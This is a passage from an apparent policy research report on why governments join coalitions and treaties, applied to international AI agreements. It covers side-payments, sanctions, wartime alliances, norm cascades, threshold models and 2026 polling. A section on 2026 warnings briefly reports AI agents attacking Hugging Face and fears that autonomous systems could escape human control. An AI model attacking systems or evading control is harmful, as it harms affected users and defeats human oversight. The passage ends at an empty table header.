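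The Iraq study also found, perhaps more importantly for AI, that former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led Cold War alliance, were much more likely to join than other states, and that states far from Iraq were more likely to join than those nearby. Iraq posed little threat to Bulgaria or Estonia. Riegler and colleagues think these governments were balancing against Russia, helping the United States in Iraq in order to move closer to the West and out of Russia's reach. A government might sign an American text on AI for a similar reason, and its signature would then be weak evidence of its views on AI.

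The doctoral thesis *Going Above and Beyond* also supports this view. It compared dependence on the leader with two rival explanations of why states join coalitions, one of which was threat, and found the most consistent support for dependence.

### How a leader recruits partners

Statistics of this kind leave out the bargaining. In a 1965 memo that Henke found, John McNaughton, an American assistant secretary of defense, sorted possible contributors to the Vietnam War by what it would take to get their troops. Australia could supply two more battalions without any "cumshaw", slang for a payoff. Greece, Taiwan, the Philippines and Thailand might come for something like $300–500 million. Getting troops from Germany, Israel, Spain, Turkey or the UK would involve "selling our souls".

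*Buying Allies* (Henke 2019), the main study of these payments, covers seven operations from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia. Some payments cover the costs of taking part, such as transport and equipment. The rest are *side-payments*, rewards unrelated to the operation, such as debt relief, a trade agreement or the lifting of sanctions. Henke finds that payment has become normal and groups recipients by why they need it.

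Some governments want to help but cannot afford to. Colombia's president, a committed anticommunist, offered a frigate for the Korean War but added 1,068 soldiers only after the United States explained that it would reimburse the cost. The United States then paid Colombia $500,000 a month.

Some states have something the leader badly needs but are reluctant to provide it. In 2003 the United States wanted to move about 60,000 troops across Turkey to attack Iraq from the north. It offered Turkey a $4 billion grant or a $34 billion loan at half the market interest rate, as well as military aid and trade concessions. The Turkish parliament rejected the deployment on 1 March.

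Other governments treat the operation as an opportunity. In 1951, South Africa threatened to pull out of Korea unless it could buy American jets, and got them for $5,447 each instead of the usual $58,000. It also gained American protection in the UN from criticism of apartheid.

Such deals can involve small concessions. Randall Newnham's 2008 study of the Iraq coalition, *Coalition of the Bribed and Bullied?*, collected examples of aid, trade deals, investment and threats of sanctions, and concluded that both rewards and threats can work. One reward went to Bulgaria, which had asked the US Commerce Department for years to classify it as a market economy. The department did so in February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion.

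Newnham's conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that American aid did not predict which states went to Iraq. This is probably partly because aid statistics miss changes of legal status, cheap loans and promises of support for a committee seat. The leader may also pay the most to the states least willing to join. Across many countries, high payments would then be associated with reluctance as often as with participation, even if each payment made the recipient more likely to join.

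Henke finds that a superpower recruiting small states for a military operation often fails to get favourable terms, because it has to recruit in the open. It reveals how much it wants their contributions by telephoning governments, lobbying at summits and asking publicly, while they can hide the least they would have accepted. It has to offer more as the operation becomes less popular. South Korea's president, whose country depended on American protection, made a contribution to the operation in Iraq conditional on a change in the American position on North Korea's nuclear programme, and in essence got it.

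Other states sometimes help the leader pay. Germany, Japan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia covered much of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States collected more than $16 billion to distribute to coalition members.

### Sanctions, visible costs and institutions

Economic sanctions resemble chip export controls more closely than wars do, because with both sanctions and export controls a leader asks other governments to make their own firms give up sales. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examined sanctions since the Second World War and found that other states cooperated more when the leading state visibly bore costs of its own and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. When other governments see the leader bearing costs, they are persuaded that it will not drop the policy and leave them exposed. The institution ties the sanctions to other things they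 value, so they have more to lose by breaking ranks.

Evidence from military coalitions supports the part about institutions. In Henke's rerun of Lake's data, a UN mandate made the odds that a state would join about seven times as high, while approval from a regional organisation had no clear effect. Voters also seem to care about UN approval. LSE's *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015) reports a survey of the Japanese public in which a coalition of friendly states did little to improve opinion of an American military action, and approval by the Security Council did more.

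A leader can still build a coalition without an institution. The United States failed to get UN approval for the invasion of Iraq, but 38 other countries sent troops at some point. By Henke's count, the United States spent roughly $1.5 billion between 2003 and 2006 reimbursing them, so it paid for some of the support that the legitimacy of UN approval might have secured.

Daniel Drezner's 2000 study of sanctions found that, without the support of an international organisation, sanctions with more participants tend to be worse at changing the target's behaviour. The likely cause is that governments promise to take part and then let their firms go back to selling. A leader can therefore assemble a large coalition and end up with a less effective measure than it would have had alone. This finding is compatible with Martin's account of why states join.

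The chip controls of October 2022 meet one of Martin's two conditions, because they restricted American equipment makers' sales to China months before Japan and the Netherlands placed matching rules on their own firms. They do not meet the other, because they began as a national measure with no international institution behind them. Drezner's evidence suggests that whether the licensing rules that followed stay strict matters more than how many governments adopt them.

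### Whether recruited partners stay

A common objection to rewarding states for joining a coalition is that they contribute little and leave early, and there is some support for this. Henke notes that a leader cannot monitor its partners everywhere and can hardly punish them when it has few others to turn to. A government that joined for a reward may therefore keep its troops out of danger, and may retaliate if the reward doesn't arrive. Poland reportedly lost interest in Iraq after its firms failed to win the reconstruction contracts it had expected and the United States refused to drop visa requirements for Poles.

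But paid partners have sometimes contributed a lot. South Korea sent more than 42,000 troops to Vietnam under two agreements, in 1965 and 1966, and received roughly $1 billion in pay and allowances between 1965 and 1970. The United States paid $5,000–7,800 a year for each Korean soldier, compared with about $13,000 for each of its own. Gannon and Kent (2021), in *Keeping Your Friends Close, but Acquaintances Closer*, argue more generally that states with weak ties to the leader make unexpectedly large contributions because they want a closer relationship and have more need to prove it than states whose alliances are already secure.

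Domestic politics matters more than payment in decisions to leave a coalition. In *Coalition of the Leaving*, Cantir (2011) compared four explanations for why states withdrew from Iraq or cut their forces: security, autonomy, costs and benefits, and domestic politics. Cantir concluded that commitments to such coalitions are fragile because they depend heavily on politics at home. Where more parliamentary parties opposed the war, governments sent fewer troops. Spain withdrew more than a thousand soldiers in 2004, after a party that had promised to leave the unpopular war won the election. Italy, Denmark and the Netherlands left later. The Czech Republic stayed but cut its force from 300 soldiers to about 20.

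Spain and Italy are not among Henke's examples of paid partners, so early departure is at least as much a problem with rich countries that volunteer as with poor countries that are recruited. Domestic pressure to leave is probably a smaller risk for AI commitments. Parliaments usually had to renew the Iraq deployments every year, while a licensing rule tends to stay in place until it is repealed, and enforcing it does not put voters' relatives in danger. Opposition is more likely to come from companies that lose sales, and they tend to lobby for exceptions more than for a public exit.

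### What this implies for AI commitments

Walt, Schweller and Henke differ on who would follow first. If Walt is right, states that feel threatened by China would be the first to match an American measure aimed at China, and distant states would hold back. Schweller would also expect early support from states that face no threat but think the American side will win the competition in AI and want part of the gains. Henke's findings suggest that the early joiners would be the governments American officials know best. Japan and the Netherlands, which matched the equipment controls in 2023, are both close to Washington. Both also have firms at a chokepoint, so the United States needed them. The Netherlands is a long way from China, which fits Walt's account less well, but two countries are far too few to settle the question.

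What followers ask for should depend on how much the leader needs them. A declaration needs signatories, but most are interchangeable, so an ordinary signatory has little to bargain with and little reason to demand concessions. A country that makes an irreplaceable machine is in a position like Turkey's in 2003, when the United States wanted to invade Iraq from Turkish territory. It can ask for a great deal, including things unrelated to AI, and its parliament or its companies may still refuse.

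The most obvious incentive the United States can offer is access to advanced chips. Export licences cost the American budget nothing, and the office that grants them can later withhold them, so they can serve as both reward and threat. But supplying chips puts more compute in more countries. If the agreement is meant to limit who can train powerful models, each member recruited this way makes the limit harder to enforce. Cash, trade concessions or defence guarantees would avoid this, but they cost the leader more.

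A leader that changes course would lose some followers sooner than others. Governments that joined for a reward have no reason to stay once it stops, and it may stop even if the leader does not change course. *Going Above and Beyond* finds that the rewards for joining coalitions are temporary, and attributes this to how little attention a powerful state gives a much weaker partner. Governments that joined because they fear the leader's rival might keep their commitments for a while without the leader.

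A leader loses more support by attacking its followers than by losing interest in them. Schweller argues that Napoleon's attacks on his own allies produced the coalition that finally beat him, after British diplomacy had failed to build one. In January 2026, Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that the world's reaction to President Trump's threats should surprise nobody. Middle powers that conclude they cannot trust American goodwill might still want rules on AI, but they would seek them among themselves or buy more of their technology elsewhere. Because one country has most of the world's compute, they have few other suppliers and may keep complying for some time after they stop wanting to.

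## The view that states join against a shared danger

Walt argued that states unite against whichever power threatens them most. The same reasoning could apply to a threat that is not a state. If governments came to see advanced AI as a danger to all of them, they might join even their rivals in accepting strict limits on it, without payment or pressure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) applies this idea to a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The institute had already published a draft agreement for a halt led by the United States and China, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). People often ask its staff why states would make sacrifices for a halt and work with their rivals to maintain it. The essay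 argues that rivals have done this in wartime, and lists seven coalitions formed to defeat an urgent external threat. The earliest is the league of Athens, Sparta and other Greek cities against Persia in 481 BC, and the latest is the coalition against the Islamic State, in which the United States and Iran fought the same enemy in Iraq.

### Rivals in wartime

The essay's best-known example is the alliance between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. Winston Churchill had long opposed communism, but when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 he told the British that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger".

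Less encouragingly, these rivals united only after Germany had attacked them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had faced the same threat in the summer of 1939, when an alliance might have prevented the war, but their negotiations failed and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead.

The essay uses the war mainly to show how much states will spend when they think their survival is at stake. At its peak the war cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP, and the institute expects a halt to cost far less. But a country at war spends money on its own defence, whereas a country that halts AI gives up future benefits that a rival might gain by cheating.

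In the Second United Front, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war to fight Japan. They too were late. The essay dates the front from 1936, five years after Japan seized Manchuria. It calls the alliance "brief and uneasy", and the two sides' troops fought each other in 1941. Full civil war resumed in 1946, the year after Japan surrendered.

The institute accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. By its own dates, none of the seven lasted more than about ten years and three lasted about two, but it says a halt might have to last for decades. It responds that members can plan for what comes afterwards, as the Allies did in 1944 when they designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods. All seven examples are coalitions that formed, so they show that enemies can unite but not how often they do. Estimating that would require a list that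 included failures like the one in 1939.

### Whether AI is an enemy in the same sense

The essay's author concedes that the threat from AI may not be clear, external or defeatable.

The author expects the threat to become clearer with time and hopes this will happen soon enough. Governments in 1941 could see the German army, but a government that halts AI has to act on a forecast. The author does not assume that everyone will believe the forecast, and thinks it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone while the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

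The essay suggests that it is easy to picture a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. This may help people imagine the harm, but the data centre would belong to a member of the coalition or to one of its companies. The essay grants that the prospect of unlimited wealth and power would tempt some actors whatever the risk. This temptation is probably the most serious difference from a wartime alliance, because members would have to spend much of their effort watching each other. It makes a halt look more like arms control, or like the pause in Gan's model, where each country gains by cheating.

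States allied against Germany could tell they had won when it surrendered. A halt on AI systems that nobody has yet built would succeed when people knew how to build them safely, and governments might disagree for years about whether they did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Most only set out how a single state can leave. Signatories to an AI limit would also need to agree on which danger they had signed to prevent, and the possibilities range from human extinction to unemployment. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming development. Governments would therefore sign without knowing those conditions.

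### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better precedent for a lasting agreement. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. Finke calls this degree of international control unprecedented for a voluntary agreement and attributes it to a strong belief in the danger. President John F. Kennedy told the UN in 1961 that "mankind must put an end to war", or war would put an end to mankind. He reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had carried at least a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

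States had reasons to join besides belief in a shared danger. The treaty promised members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and both superpowers wanted other states to sign. This benefit and the superpowers' influence could explain part of the treaty's success, but one case is not enough to tell how much.

Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI limit would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Finke bases this partly on a 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by leading AI scientists and executives from the United States and China but by no government. Finke also argues that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably share this fear. That assumption is reasonable for designing a treaty, but it doesn't help predict whether states would negotiate one.

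The nuclear treaty also placed fewer demands on the five recognised nuclear powers, which kept their weapons and did not have to accept the inspections required of other members. The institute points out that its own agreement would bind superpowers as well as other states, so the United States and China would give up the most. A limit on computing power would also be less effective than a limit on bomb material, since Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a fixed limit.

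Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. For AI, Finke suggests four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to catch up with them.

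### Waiting for a crisis

In *The Coalition*, states act before the worst happens, but researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, expect them to act afterwards. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the present conflict of interests. The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers care more about access to AI than about rules. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for them than cooperation, but only for a while, because attention would move on and the old interests would return.

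The clearest example offered for this view is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The IAEA already existed, so governments had somewhere to negotiate. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and officials understood how it was spreading. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board as the successor to an existing forum, and regulators agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

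Other crises produced less cooperation. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion. It led to stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms for state behavior, both much weaker than a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed, although the pandemic harmed every country.

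An AI accident might well resemble WannaCry more than the financial crisis. It could hurt some countries far more than others, and companies hold most of the evidence that governments would need to establish the cause. The argument also depends on the crisis being survivable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt before any such crisis because it thinks that losing control of a superintelligence could end human civilisation.

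Smaller states have a particular reason to prepare. Developing countries had little say in the banking rules that followed the financial crisis, and some had to live with them anyway. A government that expects something similar with AI may join a network of safety institutes now to have a place in later negotiations, even if it doubts the network will achieve much before then.

### How governments responded in 2026

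Governments received several warnings about AI in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that increasingly autonomous systems could escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development with outside evaluators and international cooperation. The American and Chinese governments both treated the warnings as a matter of rivalry. According to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), President Trump rejected new guardrails as a gift to China, while Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to contain their country.

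The American position later softened a little. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, by the end of September Trump and about twenty technology executives had agreed on voluntary safety measures, including independent evaluations of models, but without new binding federal rules.

European politicians showed more alarm. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that politicians in London were treating AI as a threat to national and global security. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people building the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* took her remark as support for a pause. Von der Leyen also announced talks with the leading laboratories and work with other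 countries on model testing and early warning.

This is some evidence for the shared-danger view, since Washington was not asking Europe to slow down. But the EU has almost no frontier developers apart from France's Mistral, so it would lose less from a pause than the United States would. The EU has also been spending billions on supercomputers to catch up, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). A government convinced that the race was deadly would presumably reconsider that spending.

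### What the public would support

Many people in Western countries take the danger seriously. In mid-September 2026 the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, and between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. News of the warnings probably raised these figures, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March, at 53%.

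The clearest survey question about a treaty comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland. In February, researchers asked American adults from online panels whether they favoured the United States working with other countries on "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". Of the roughly 2,000 people who answered, 77% were in favour and 22% against. Support was 82% among Democrats, 78% among Republicans and 63% among independents. But the question mentioned no costs, and respondents supported nearly every proposal in the survey. Of the seven AI proposals, only government audits of existing programs got less support, at 74%.

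Pollsters have asked more often about slowing or halting AI, and the answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. The table includes a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, and one from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter AI rules.

| Choice offered | Respondents (2026) | Result | Source |
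|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, or keep building stronger models | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, September | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | Irtafax |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | US adults, September | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up | El Balad |
| Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
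| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 1,007 likely US voters, June | 66% standards, 21% ban | AI Policy Institute |

Two-thirds of American voters support a ban when asked only whether they support or oppose it, but only about a fifth choose one when safety standards are also an option. The questions differ in other ways, but a treaty that set standards would probably be easier to defend at home than the halt the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants.

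An experiment in seven countries gives a better idea of how much people care whether rules are international. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Making the rules international raised it by only about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The 77% of Americans who favour a treaty may therefore mostly want regulation, without minding much whether it is international.

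Americans are not hostile to shared oversight either. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage very capable systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", but more than half of those who named an option picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

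Fear of AI can also increase support for using it against rivals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed nine countries and found, to the researchers' surprise, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. Western worries about AI are also not shared everywhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. A treaty that needed very wide membership would have to appeal to many governments whose voters are not especially afraid of AI.

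Support may also depend on what other countries do. In the Politico poll, 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind if that made AI safer, but nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. Some of them might accept a limit that also bound China. No experiment on AI appears to have tested this. Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether the rules were international, but did not tell people which or how many countries would follow them.

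## The view that states join because others have

The fourth explanation is that each signature makes the next government more willing to sign, until even governments with little interest in the subject join. In Barrett's models, by contrast, each new member makes free riding more attractive. The trade ban described earlier also made joining more attractive as membership grew, but there governments joined to avoid losing trade, whereas here reputation alone may be enough.

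### How a norm spreads

In political science, a *norm* is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how norms spread among states, drawing mainly on the campaigns for women's suffrage and for limits on warfare.

A norm needs promoters who can persuade governments to accept it. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral. Once enough governments have accepted a norm, a *norm cascade* begins, in which other states adopt it quickly, often without any domestic demand for it. Eventually governments take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

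American campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own campaigners, but after that some did so without any.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely begins to spread quickly before a third of states have adopted it. One of their examples is women's suffrage, which twenty states, about a third of the total, had accepted by 1930. Another is the ban on anti-personnel land mines, which about a third of states supported in May 1997. By December, 124 had signed the treaty. A third of today's nearly 200 states would be about 65, roughly three times as many as have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

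It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 probably helped. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the ban. Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can take off partly because great powers oppose them. A limit on training frontier AI would be harder to establish over US opposition, since most of that training takes place in the United States.

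States that join during a cascade want to look legitimate, to belong, or to be well thought of. Legitimacy abroad also helps at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. Governments insecure about their standing should therefore be the keenest to join. On this account, a middle power that wants recognition in AI might sign a text early even if doing so improves neither its safety nor its chip supply.

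The one-third figure is a tentative hypothesis, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has explained why tipping happens. The figure also comes from campaigns that succeeded. Many norms never tip. The norm promoted by the international temperance campaign didn't, although many of the same people ran the campaign for women's suffrage. One explanation is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short. Human extinction would be bodily harm, but the chain from a training run to extinction is long and disputed. A norm against chatbots that harm children might spread more easily.

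### Why the second joiner matters

The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled tipping points mathematically. Schelling studied how neighbourhoods become segregated when residents leave once too many of their own group have left. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, extended this to any yes-or-no decision whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have made the same choice, such as whether to join a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining exceed the drawbacks for that person.

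Suppose ten states are considering an agreement. One will join whatever the others do, another will join once one state has, another once two have, and so on up to a state that will join only after the other nine. The first state joins, so the second joins, then the third, until all ten are members.

If the state that would join after one other state had instead required two, the first state would still join, but no state would be willing to be second, and the process would stop there.

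| Number of others each state needs | States that join |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| **1**, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |

If r states have joined so far, the total after the next round is the number of states whose threshold is r or less. The process ends when that total stops growing.

The agreement loses nine members without the second joiner and ten without the leader, so the second joiner matters almost as much. Yet the average state in the first group needs 4.5 others to join before it does, compared with 4.6 in the second. Granovetter made the same point with two nearly identical crowds of 100 people. He imagined newspapers describing one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker. Similarly, a commentator might call an AI agreement with ten members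 a consensus and one with a single member a failure, even though the governments wanted nearly the same things.

The model also suggests that when nobody wants to be second, the leader should pay one state to join. In the second group, this could be any of the other nine, even the most reluctant. With two members, the two states that need two others join, and the rest follow in turn, so one side-payment brings in all nine. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that a group can have more than one stable outcome. This group has two, with one member or with ten.

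If states apply the same thresholds to staying, the process can also reverse. When the leader of the first group leaves, the state that needed nine others sees only eight others and leaves, then the state that needed eight leaves, and so on until nobody remains. Granovetter's simplest version does not allow for leaving, and real treaties usually require notice, so a collapse would probably be slower and less complete.

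Real states also don't give every signature equal weight. A signature from Japan would presumably move more governments than one from a state with no chips or AI companies. States can have the same threshold for different reasons. A government might wait for others because it fears losing sales to their firms, because it doesn't want to join alone, or because it wants to see whether the commitment works. The model is therefore compatible with the cost-benefit view, and is useful mainly for showing how much can depend on the order in which states join.

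A state's threshold for joining is hard to observe, but some treaties contain a similar condition. The Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after five ratifications, which protects early members from being bound alone.

### Imitation in treaty ratification

Environmental treaties offer some of the best data on whether states copy each other. In *State power and diffusion processes in the ratification of global environmental treaties*, Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz (2016) followed 166 countries and eight treaties from 1981 to 2008. For each year, they estimated how a country's odds of ratifying (the chance that it does, divided by the chance that it doesn't) depended on who had ratified by the end of the previous year. Their coefficients imply the following multipliers on those odds for a country of average power. Except for the superpowers, each multiplier corresponds to a rise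 of one standard deviation in the share of the group that had ratified.

| Who had already ratified | Odds multiplied by, 1981–1990 | Odds multiplied by, 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or the Soviet Union/Russia | 4.5–4.9 | no clear effect |
| Fellow members of international organisations | 1.7–1.8 | no clear effect |
| Nearby countries | no clear effect | 1.25–1.28 |
| Countries with diplomatic ties | no clear effect | 1.23–1.25 |
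| Countries that share a language | no clear effect | 1.21–1.22 |

During the last decade of the Cold War, countries mostly followed a superpower. Afterwards, the average country followed its neighbours and peers. Weaker countries imitated more. After 1990, the neighbour effect was 1.25 for a country of average power but about 1.06 for one a standard deviation stronger. Weaker countries also kept following the United States and Russia, and copied countries with similar incomes and religions.

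The earlier period is not clearly the better guide to AI, even though AI again has two leading states. The superpowers often ratified the same environmental treaties, and the estimate does not show whom a country would follow if Washington and Beijing backed rival agreements. Yamagata and colleagues warn that their results do not extend beyond the eight treaties they studied.

In *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019) estimated, for each pair of states, whether one state's ratification made the other's more or less likely over the next three years. Positive influence was more common between countries at similar levels of economic development. They also estimated that if the United States had not ratified the UN climate convention in 1992, Russia's chance of ratifying by 2000 would have been about 40% instead of 85%.

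However, they found that when one state's ratification seemed to deter another, the two were more likely to be on the same continent. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University suggests the reason is free riding, since a country may benefit most when its neighbours restrain pollution. It adds that such deterrence was much less common than positive influence. The case for imitation is therefore stronger among similar countries than among neighbours.

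Campbell and colleagues say their results are correlations. One of the strongest positive links they found is from Cape Verde to Botswana. They suggest that Cape Verde is an opinion leader because it is an island state vulnerable to climate change. But with so many possible pairs of states, some links are probably coincidences.

States also seem to copy each other after joining. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, found that whether a member of the UN Convention against Torture submits its required reports depends heavily on whether neighbouring countries do.

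### Treaties as filters

The order in which states join may also reflect when each became ready. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted it imposed restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

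Most of the change came before states signed, so the treaty may have had less effect than it appears to. In the four years or so before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, so differences in their health may come from who chose it rather than from the drug.

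Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein statistically accounted for unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that lead a state both to sign and to comply. With this adjustment, the estimated effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost vanished after that. This evidence suggests that the treaty mainly screened for states that already complied.

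Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, since a government that lifts restrictions so that it can sign has already responded to the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this objection, arguing that governments building a reputation would hardly let their behaviour slip after the year of signing, but on average it did slip.

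In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins also argued that von Stein's estimator was unreliable and that von Stein had changed several modelling choices at once. When they kept the other choices and removed only the correction for selection, the estimated first-year effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so selection explained little of the gap between the two studies. They then matched between 42 and 47 signatories with similar countries that had not signed. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 points less likely to impose restrictions. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and matching cannot account for differences between countries that nobody measured.

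The two sides disagree about how much a treaty changes its members. Both accept that states that join already differ from those that don't, and this difference is what matters for explaining why they join. The EU's ratification of the AI convention fits this pattern, because the EU had already passed its AI Act.

A treaty can filter out states only if something stops them from joining. *The Cost of Commitment* (Hathaway, 2003) reports that 47% of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50% of those with none. For the torture convention, the figure was about 40% in both groups. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) models when a state might join a treaty it does not intend to keep. The IMF checked its candidates, but no one checks whether a government already follows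 an AI declaration before it signs, so a signature is weak evidence that the government was already careful.

### Telling a cascade from a common cause

If a few governments sign an AI text in the first year, many in the second and a few in the third, the cause could be a cascade. It could also be a serious AI accident to which each government responded separately, with most taking about two years to decide. Women's suffrage spread quickly in the twenty years after 1930, but that period includes the aftermath of the Second World War, when many countries wrote new constitutions. Some of them might have given women the vote then regardless of what other countries did.

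Similar countries often face the same pressures, so finding that they join together does not show that they join because others have. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this problem by looking only at what others had done by the previous year and by controlling for democracy, industry, the treaty and the passage of time. Unmeasured causes could still explain some of the pattern.

Better evidence of copying comes from a state that joins for a reason its peers do not share, such as a change of government or a payment from the state leading the effort. If its peers then join sooner than similar countries elsewhere, they are probably following it. A government that had already written testing rules when its neighbours signed was probably ready to join anyway, whereas one with no AI industry, no public concern and no earlier policy is more likely to be copying.

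This view is hard to test with AI declarations because many governments sign on the same day at a summit, so the published list does not show who decided first. The order may be recorded only in diplomatic correspondence, where one government promises to sign if another does. Texts that stay open for signature are easier to study because each new signature has a date.

The clearest test of this view might be a leading state withdrawing for domestic reasons. If other governments also left while the danger stayed the same, they had probably joined because of the leader or each other.

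## Who signed AI declarations from 2023 to 2026, and which leader they followed

Since February 2023, governments have signed at least ten international declarations and calls on AI. The United States and China have each signed some and refused others, which allows a rough test of the four explanations. If states follow a powerful leader, governments that depend on Washington should stay out when the United States refuses to sign. If states join when membership benefits them, fewer should sign as the commitments become firmer. If they join out of shared fear, the alarms of 2026 should have led more of them to sign. If they join because others have, a text that stays open should keep gaining signatures after its launch.

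| Text | Date | Sponsor | Signatories | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
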